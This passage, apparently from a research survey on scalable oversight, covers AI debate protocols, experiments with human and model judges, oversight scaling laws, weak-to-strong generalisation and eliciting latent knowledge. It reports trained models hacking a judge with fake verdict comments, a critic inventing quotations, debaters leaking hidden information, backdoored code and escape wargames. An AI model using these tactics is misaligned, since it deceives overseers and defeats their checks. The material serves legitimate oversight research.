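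The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he insists there must be a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a true argument. In this example the judge could run the quick test, but there may be no such test for a long argument that an AI system is safe, or that its 200-page report is honest.

### Making Alice write everything out

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal, prevents obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob may then point to one step, and he wins if the judge finds it wrong. Otherwise, Alice wins. An argument that rules out every possible factor of x would be far too long to write, so Alice can't use it. Any argument she can write out is short enough for Bob to check step by step.

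The method gets its name because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays fixed as the argument gets longer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine training a model to draft contracts in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. A person would judge the same small number of sentences from each contract, whatever its length.

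The drawback is that Alice must be able to produce an argument that a sufficiently patient person could check from beginning to end. In the software example, she would have to document how every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection Bob might raise. Ordinary debate avoids this work by expanding only the part in dispute. A system that reached a correct answer through intuition it can't explain would lose the debate or be unable to begin it.

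### Making Bob estimate instead of search

Prover-estimator debate still zooms in on parts of the claim, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability p that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no at random, with probability p of yes, and pays Alice a small reward if it matches her answer.
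2. Alice says whether Bob's current estimate is too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1), and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim, written M, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice receives w × (her +1, 0 or −1) × (M − p), where p is Bob's earlier estimate and w is the weight of the round. Bob receives the negative of this.
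5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process with Bob's estimate for it as the new p.
6. At the end, the human judge's answer takes the place of M.

Suppose Bob gave a probability of 0.8 that an export feature works, and his estimates for the subclaims now imply 0.5. On average, Alice gains 0.3w if she said that 0.8 was too high and loses 0.3w if she said it was too low.

This removes the benefit of obfuscation. Suppose Alice divides a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false, so his estimates imply that the whole claim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.01 and she can collect almost nothing.

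Bob might also try to cheat by giving low probabilities to a true argument. He must then either return to the truth at some point, which makes his estimates inconsistent, or keep lying until the judge corrects him. The weight w grows with each round, so what an honest Alice gains when either happens outweighs everything she lost before.

She can count on this only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's true answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Reversing the results of a random quarter of the favourable studies would leave only half of all the studies in favour. That would overturn the claim, so ρ = 4. By contrast, an argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be right has ρ = 100, because one wrong step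 changes the conclusion, even if each step has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the wrong one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d rounds of division:

- **For an honest prover:** if Alice can find a stable division and answer every subclaim, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- **For an honest estimator:** whatever strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who limits her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

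Alice therefore does best by being right. However, this result holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's, so she has to settle on hers before he trains against it. "Somewhat more computing power" also understates the bound on Bob's work, which includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each division. With 10 subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion.

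If a true argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it and the protocol rejects a correct answer. This is safer than accepting a wrong answer, but it means the protocol can't be used for most mathematical proofs, in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending such steps to a computer proof checker and reserving debate for evidence that accumulates, as in empirical science.

The original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which a revision corrected in July 2026. The three researchers who found and fixed the error have since published a simpler protocol with a colleague from the group.

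### Making Alice avoid fragile arguments

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) no longer ask Bob for probabilities. Alice divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob objects that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, a calculation determines whether he is right. If the argument passes, he picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

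Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that a majority is enough. If most of the papers actually don't support it, she must have miscounted at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one by picking at random from the 66. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, one miscounted paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He wins instead by objecting that her argument is too fragile.

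Over d rounds, Bob exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this bound is only 1 in 64, so developers would have to run the debate many times. About 300 runs would raise the probability of exposing a liar above 99%. By comparison, if each claim divides into 99 subclaims, checking all the subclaims three levels down would take about 970,000 judgements.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Progress on more fragile arguments would therefore have to come from knowing something about how people judge rather than from cleverer protocols.

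### Honest debaters with something else to say

A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a biased impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, correctly argues that it is, but she chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, a question nobody asked the judge to consider.

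Holland and colleagues describe a debater's total payoff as Φ + λΨ, where Φ measures success in the debate, Ψ measures success at some hidden aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives that aim. Many arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose one that also increases Ψ, with little or no reduction in Φ.

One version of doubly-efficient debate deals with human judgements that vary. At each step, Alice estimates the probability of a yes, and a random draw based on her estimate settles the step. Bob can challenge an estimate, and the judge then settles the challenge by collecting many human answers. Alice's hidden aim is to reveal a fact with two possible values, so she shifts every estimate slightly up or down, depending on which value is true.

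The shifts hardly affect Alice's chance of winning if each shift Δ is smaller than 1/(16d), where d here measures how sensitive the final answer is to individual steps. But over T steps, the information in the record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the record reveals most of the fact.

The theorem is narrower than the bridge example. It measures how much the record reveals, not whether a judge would notice or be swayed. Alice's shifted estimates are also slightly false, so she isn't steering the judge with true evidence alone. The smallest value of d in the proof is 150, which limits each shift to about 0.04 percentage points, so it would take millions of steps to reveal much. With the same value of d, the judge would need about 20 million human answers to settle one challenge. Practical versions would need much better constants before anyone could say how serious the leak is.

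Another of their examples comes closer to paltering. A system has to find a marked entry in a list, and any marked entry is a correct answer. By favouring entries from one half of the list, it can send a signal without giving a wrong answer, so Bob has no false statement to attack.

Their partial remedy lets Bob also challenge a run of estimates that all lean the same way. In their analysis, an honest Alice still wins a true case at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts her estimates by large enough amounts wins less than 1% of the time. This guarantee covers none of the shifts that were safe for her under the original rules unless the run is longer than 256 steps, and longer runs take the judge more work to check. The remedy also wouldn't stop someone from choosing between equally true pieces of evidence.

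Holland and colleagues suggest that mechanism design, the study of rules that give self-interested participants a reason to behave as the designer wants, might help further. They point to work by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) on how to encourage honesty and obedience when an agent's preferences and capabilities are unknown. The developers face this problem because they don't know λ. If a debater cares enough about its hidden aim, a modest penalty for inaccurate estimates won't change what it does.

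### When the judge is the one who is wrong

The theory of debate defines a correct answer as one that follows from the human judgements on which the argument rests. Random errors in those judgements make lies harder to detect. In the 300-run example, an honest Alice should never lose, so a single loss proves that she lied. But if the judge gets 1% of the last steps wrong, an honest Alice will lose about 1% of her debates and a dishonest Alice about 2.5%. Developers could still tell the two apart with enough runs.

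Systematic error is worse, because repetition doesn't reduce it. If every judge thinks a fund's past returns guarantee its future ones, that belief counts as fact in the theory, and debate rewards the debater who relies on it. Geoffrey Irving discussed the problem in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, and the prover-estimator paper lists it as a problem its protocol leaves open.

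Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build the judge's mistakes into the theory. Their setup has one AI adviser and no opponent. A person questions the adviser and carries out checks, rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it once enough have passed. To use the theory, someone has to supply, for each round, an upper limit on how often a false claim passes the check and another on how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

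Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time. It then survives five checks at most about 3% of the time. But if the judge wrongly fails 5% of the checks that a true claim should pass, a true claim survives all five only 77% of the time. With ten checks, the false claim survives at most about 0.1% of the time and the true claim 60%. Debate theory has no such trade-off when it assumes a perfect judge.

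Their method has the same difficulty with fragile claims as debate. In one of their examples, an organiser tests whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts by checking requirements at random. If only one requirement is broken, she would need about three times as many random checks as there are requirements to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so checking each requirement once would take less work. The method also needs values for the two error rates, and the study didn't measure how often people make mistakes.

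### Which goals fit the theory

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc exclude statements that have no definite truth value. The debate results rely less explicitly on a similar assumption, that the judge has a fixed answer at the last step, or at least a stable probability of giving each answer.

Some questions about honesty meet this condition. Suppose Alice defends the report "All 40 tests pass, and the export feature is ready for release." Bob says that the agent disabled two tests that had failed on large files. Alice replies that the customer doesn't need large files, and Bob quotes a line from the customer's request that asks for them. The judge can check the request for that line. Debate seems well suited to omissions like this one, because Bob wins by naming what Alice left out.

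If the request doesn't mention large files, the debaters may end up disputing whether a reasonable reader would have wanted to know about them. The judge can answer but has nothing to check the answer against, and another judge might answer differently. In Liang and colleagues' studies, the people who rated AI answers for paltering barely agreed with one another. A debater that wins on such a question has found out what its judge will accept, and training would teach it to do this more reliably.

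Splitting a question into smaller ones doesn't help if the same value judgement recurs at every level. Suppose someone has to decide how much information an adviser should volunteer to a client. Debate can settle what the client already knew and how the omission harmed her, but people would still have to decide for themselves what the adviser owed her, or write down a principle for it.

Irving and colleagues saw this difficulty in 2018, when they observed that someone could easily believe that debate works for telling a cat from a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where the judge may start with the wrong sentiment and refuse to give it up. They proposed choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and measuring whether the bias shrinks as debates get longer.

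## Does debate help judges in practice?

Debate theory assumes that debaters can find every flaw and that the judge gets the last step right. Researchers have tested what happens without those assumptions by running debates on questions with known answers and counting how often the judge picks the right side. Some found large gains in accuracy and others found none, and much of the difference comes from how they set up their experiments.

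### What the experiments compare

In many experiments, the debaters can read and quote a passage that the judge can't see, so debate helps partly by giving her evidence she didn't have. If the judge can already see everything, the debaters can only help her notice or work out what she has missed.

The result also depends on what researchers compare debate with. The baseline might be a judge who answers alone, or one who talks to a consultant, a single AI system that argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual version of consultancy, in which researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is right half the time. This is an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who accepts 80% of what the consultant tells her, true or false, will be right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of the time, and she might have done better alone. The paper also describes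 an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so their accuracy fell as the consultants improved.

In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend. A judge who always believes the system is right whenever the system is right, so this baseline is usually harder to beat.

Most experiments only instruct models to argue for a side. A few train them to win, as the inventors of debate intended, but this training also gives the models many chances to learn what fools their judge.

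### Early results

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) traces how findings on debate changed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one- or two-turn debates between people on hard reading-comprehension questions didn't significantly improve human judges' accuracy. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

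Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results from AI debaters that could quote a hidden passage, and judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. Human judges in that study reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) had language models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. On tasks where the judge could see the whole problem, the gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from showing judges evidence they couldn't otherwise see.

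### Human judges

Rahman and colleagues studied whether debate could correct opinions that people already held. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite relevant sources. The judges answered before and after three rounds of argument, during which they could ask questions.

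Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% on their first answers to 70.1% on their final answers across 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Final accuracy was about ten points higher with debate, but only about seven of those points came from debate judges improving on their first answers.

Consultancy did the most harm when the consultant defended a false answer to a judge whose initial answer was correct. Only 49.3% of those judges kept their correct answer. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

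*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used subjects that people were less likely to have followed in the news. Its 100 questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and images of black holes, and each paired a true statement with a false one. For example, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for exploratory research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn, and had no hidden text to quote. Each participant read only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't influence their answer.

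| What the judge saw | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on the question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate on a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise in the first row is statistically significant (p = .028), meaning a change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, but it raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

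The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it looks in the table. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. A simple comparison of the two groups' final scores gives a p-value of about 0.24, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. People who began with a false belief about the general topic improved from 20% to 44%, which is a large gain, but 44% is still worse than guessing.

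The second row shows results from a test of whether people learned something they could use elsewhere. After a debate about the 1970s ban, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because the final score was close to that of the main debate group. But the rise wasn't significant, and the final score was also consistent with guessing.

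A developer could get better accuracy from the same judges by combining their answers. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority answer, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. When people discussed the question with one another after the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

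### Model judges

Models could judge far more debates than people can, but Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they had several models judge their debates.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

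Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, are significant. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much accuracy in consultancy as in debate. These models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate, which also exposed them to a well-argued case for the false statement.

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct a mistaken model by instructing some judges to hold a true belief about the general topic and others to hold a false one. Debate raised overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. With Claude Sonnet 4, it seemed to push judges further towards whatever belief they had been given. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those with the false one, although neither change was significant. The judges had instructions both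 to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it for good reasons, so a judge that didn't change its mind may only have been following the first instruction.

Using several copies of one model as a panel of judges didn't help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer after the debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference to their final accuracy. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas.

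Rahman and colleagues got better results from model judges. GPT-4o was 69.8% accurate after debate, about the same as human judges. When the researchers gave it a persona with the background and COVID-19 beliefs of one of their participants, and let the debaters see the persona, its accuracy was 78.5%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was 19 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

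### Debate as a source of labels

For training, a judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones matters more than whether it changes its mind. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this ability on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic then said whether it agreed and gave its reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it considered wrong. The baseline was open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

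Elasky and colleagues scored the judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
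|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with a critic. This error matters most for training because it teaches a model to produce more wrong answers. A simpler judge prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pairing to 7.3 points, so the exact sizes are not very reliable.

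Elasky and colleagues think debate needs a critic that is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and a judge that checks what the critic tells it. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. This explanation is plausible, but the two conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in two, so it's unclear from the experiment which matters more.

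After the critic's first statement, further rounds of argument changed almost none of the judges' verdicts. This suggests that developers could get most of the benefit of debate by adding just one independent critique.

Elasky and colleagues didn't train a model on the labels, so their experiment doesn't show how well the judge would do against a model that had learned to make it accept wrong answers.

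### Training debaters to win

Kenton and colleagues did train on the judge's verdicts. Their baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They used mathematics problems with known answers, but kept those answers out of the training and used them only to measure what happened. The debate version worked like this:

1. Alice, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves a problem.
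2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, reads her solution and writes a short critique.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that doesn't change during training, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge. She began adding comments to her solutions that were written to look like the judge's own verdict, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's rewards kept rising while the accuracy of her answers fell.

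With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy held steady after peaking at 74.7%. Her accuracy was 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

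Alice also became accurate even when she was instructed to give wrong answers. Early in training she sometimes revealed that she was supposed to be wrong, but she later ignored the instruction and solved the problems. The judge's reward had more influence than the prompt, but this is a mild test because a goal learned in training might be much harder to overcome.

Bob's results were less encouraging. In early trials with no word limit, he won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which the judge tended to believe. The researchers fixed this by limiting him to 50 to 150 words, but this also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. They tried two sets of instructions, one telling Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, and the other telling him to make the strongest case against Alice. By the end of training he behaved the same way under both,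 rarely conceding and often quibbling about the wording of the problem.

Training had made Alice more accurate by giving Bob a reason to lie. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to bluff. He routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to what it had been with the stronger judge.

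It is also hard to train Bob to persuade the judge of the truth. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded him only when the judge reached the right verdict. He made slow progress, although he could learn to recognise correct solutions himself. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent for him to learn which honest arguments work.

Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems at about the same time and also saw more accurate solutions. But according to Kenton and colleagues, their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the reward hacking got worse.

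### Oversight when the gap grows

In these experiments the judge was usually only somewhat weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the gap widens. They had many models play four games in which one side, the guard, tries to oversee another, which they call the Houdini:

- **Mafia:** Five villagers discuss and vote to find the one secret killer among them.
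- **Debate:** Two debaters defend opposite answers, and a judge acts as the guard.
- **Backdoor Code:** One model hides a malicious flaw in a program, and another inspects the program.
- **Wargames:** An AI system tries to escape from a fictional company, a second tries to stop it, and a third narrates the story and decides who won.

Each model received an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role in each game. If the guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the guard wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)). Equal ratings give an even chance, and a guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

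Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling judges. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker much more than the inspector, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor.

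The results matter for recursive reward modelling, which relies on a chain of systems that each help check a stronger one. Engels and colleagues calculated a chain's chance of success by multiplying the chances for each link, so every extra link is another point where the chain can fail.

Adding links can still help by making each step smaller, but only if the game already favours the overseer. Suppose every point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and the guard has to oversee a system 400 points more capable than itself. If guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or about 6% together, so the extra link makes oversight less likely to succeed. If the game instead gives guards a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps together succeed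 58% of the time.

Engels and colleagues estimated that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, the chance of success is 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These chances generally fall as the gap grows. Debate's higher figure is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

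These figures are rough estimates for the games and don't predict how well real oversight would work. Engels and colleagues assumed that the trends they measured continue in straight lines and that the links in the chain of oversight are independent. In a real chain, a model that evaded its overseer would become the next overseer, and its faults could affect every later step. The models were also playing assigned roles, and a system with a real reason to escape might behave differently.

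### Why the results conflict

The judge's prior knowledge probably explains much of the disagreement. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their human judges began close to chance, while their model judges already knew most of the answers. Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't see the passage, and Rahman and colleagues' debaters could cite research that most people hadn't read.

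The judge also needs enough skill to use what a knowledgeable debater tells it. Claude Opus 4.5 was far more capable than Gemma, yet Gemma judged worse after hearing it debate. Qwen3-4B, another small judge, didn't benefit from its critic. The 2024 study of weak judges also found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, since they presumably knew much less than the debaters and still improved. However, no study has varied the gap between human judges and debaters in a controlled way.

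Replies may have mattered in one study and not in another because the debaters' training differed. Elasky and colleagues' critics were not trained to win, and they mostly erred by approving wrong answers, so the proposer had few false accusations to rebut. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment with the weakened judge, the critic invented evidence, and Alice needed a chance to reply and point this out.

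The same difference is a reason for caution about the simple method of adding a single critique. In preliminary trials, Kenton and colleagues used critics that didn't learn alongside Alice, and the results were no better than with no critic. An untrained critic may label ordinary answers well but still fail once a model has learned to evade it.

### Debates without an answer key

All the accuracy figures in these studies depend on researchers having the right answers, which they could look up or compute because the questions concerned medical claims, scientific discoveries, programs, puzzles and mathematics. Carro and colleagues chose such questions because a judge who changes her mind on a subjective question hasn't necessarily improved. The one exception they mention is their own earlier study of subjective questions, which measured how persuasive the debaters were but couldn't score the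 judges' accuracy.

None of the experiments measured whether the debaters were honest. In several of them, researchers told one debater to defend a statement it probably didn't believe, so these experiments tested whether a judge could detect dishonesty. Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing whether debate makes a model more honest, because they trained the debaters. But they rewarded one debater, Alice, for convincing the judge that her final answer was correct, and didn't check whether her explanation was sincere.

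Researchers disagree about how far the results will carry over to fuzzy tasks. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate could break a vague judgement into specific objections that are easier to check, such as that a research proposal relies on a hidden assumption. Kenton and colleagues worry that on subjective questions a judge will find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that only seems plausible, though neither group has tested its expectation.

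Existing evidence gives some reason to think that a debater could bring the risks missing from the investment fund's description to a client's attention. There is almost no evidence on whether judges would then correctly decide whether the description was misleading. Researchers could start by removing known facts from accurate reports, much as Saunders and colleagues planted flaws in summaries. Because they would know what was missing, they could measure whether debate helps judges notice it, but they would still have to decide which omissions are dishonest.

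## Can a strong model learn the right goal from weak or missing labels?

Amplification, critics and debate all try to improve the judgements that go into training. Another approach is to train a model on the cases people can label and rely on it to extend those labels correctly to the cases they can't. For example, engineers could read the logs of short coding sessions and mark the report on each session as honest or misleading. They would hope a model trained on those labels applies the same standard to sessions too long for anyone to read.

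A language model might learn a goal such as honesty from weak labels because it has already trained on a great deal of text about honesty. The labels would only need to pick out the right concept from the many the model has learned.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by having a small model play the part of the human supervisor:

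1. They fine-tuned a small model on ground truth and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on ground truth. Its accuracy served as the ceiling for the student.

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student does better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

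PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matches the ceiling model. PGR doesn't measure the absolute size of the improvement. With the same supervisor and a ceiling of 62%, a student that reached 61.5% would also have a PGR of 0.75.

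The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, a collection of chess puzzles, and the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | About 0.25 with the smallest supervisor and largest student | Adding a confidence loss, which raised it to nearly 0.8 |
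| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Training on the conversations without their labels first, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student to match every label, including the wrong ones. The confidence loss also rewards confidence in the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the label. Students trained this way copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The method relies on the student's prediction being more accurate than the label when the two differ, so it could also reinforce errors the student already makes.

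Ordinary fine-tuning trains the student to imitate its supervisor, so it is surprising that it works at all. Larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did, so these mistakes may be hard to learn. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations from theoretical work, such as the student's greater capacity or training that ends before the student absorbs the errors. When the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first during training and then got worse. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15, but researchers need ground truth to find that moment.

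The poor result on reward modelling matters most for alignment, because developers use reward models to train systems towards goals like honesty. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work badly for superhuman models without further research. They didn't use their reward models to train a model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the reward models would resist reward hacking.

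They give two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their version of it. Large models have had much more practice at predicting people than at predicting small models, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than small models' mistakes. Many of the test questions had also probably appeared in some form in the training text, while knowledge that no person has would not appear there. The models they tested are now old, but *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students trained by weak supervisors and models trained on ground truth.

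### From easy cases to hard ones

The labels in those experiments covered the whole task but contained mistakes. Developers could instead train models only on easy cases, where people's labels are reliable. Studies differ on how well this works. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on the past results of thousands of language models. They then fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

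The benefit was greatest at neighbouring difficulty levels and shrank as the gap grew. Sometimes the model did worse than before fine-tuning. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might generalise further.

Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, were mostly poor guides to which questions were hard for the models. So a short session log that an engineer can label easily may not give the model a simpler version of the judgement a long log requires.

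### Two ways to fit the same labels

Even perfect labels on the easy cases may not be enough to teach honesty. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault:

1. The system controls a large number of locks, sensors and other devices. For each plan it considers, a predictor works out what the vault's camera would show.
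2. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good.
3. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it.
4. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera.
5. The developers therefore add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"
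6. They train the reporter on simple plans, where people can tell what happened and label the answers correctly.

The developers want a reporter that translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms, a reporter Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the direct translator. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

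| What happens | What a person would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes, it's there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Yes | No | Yes |

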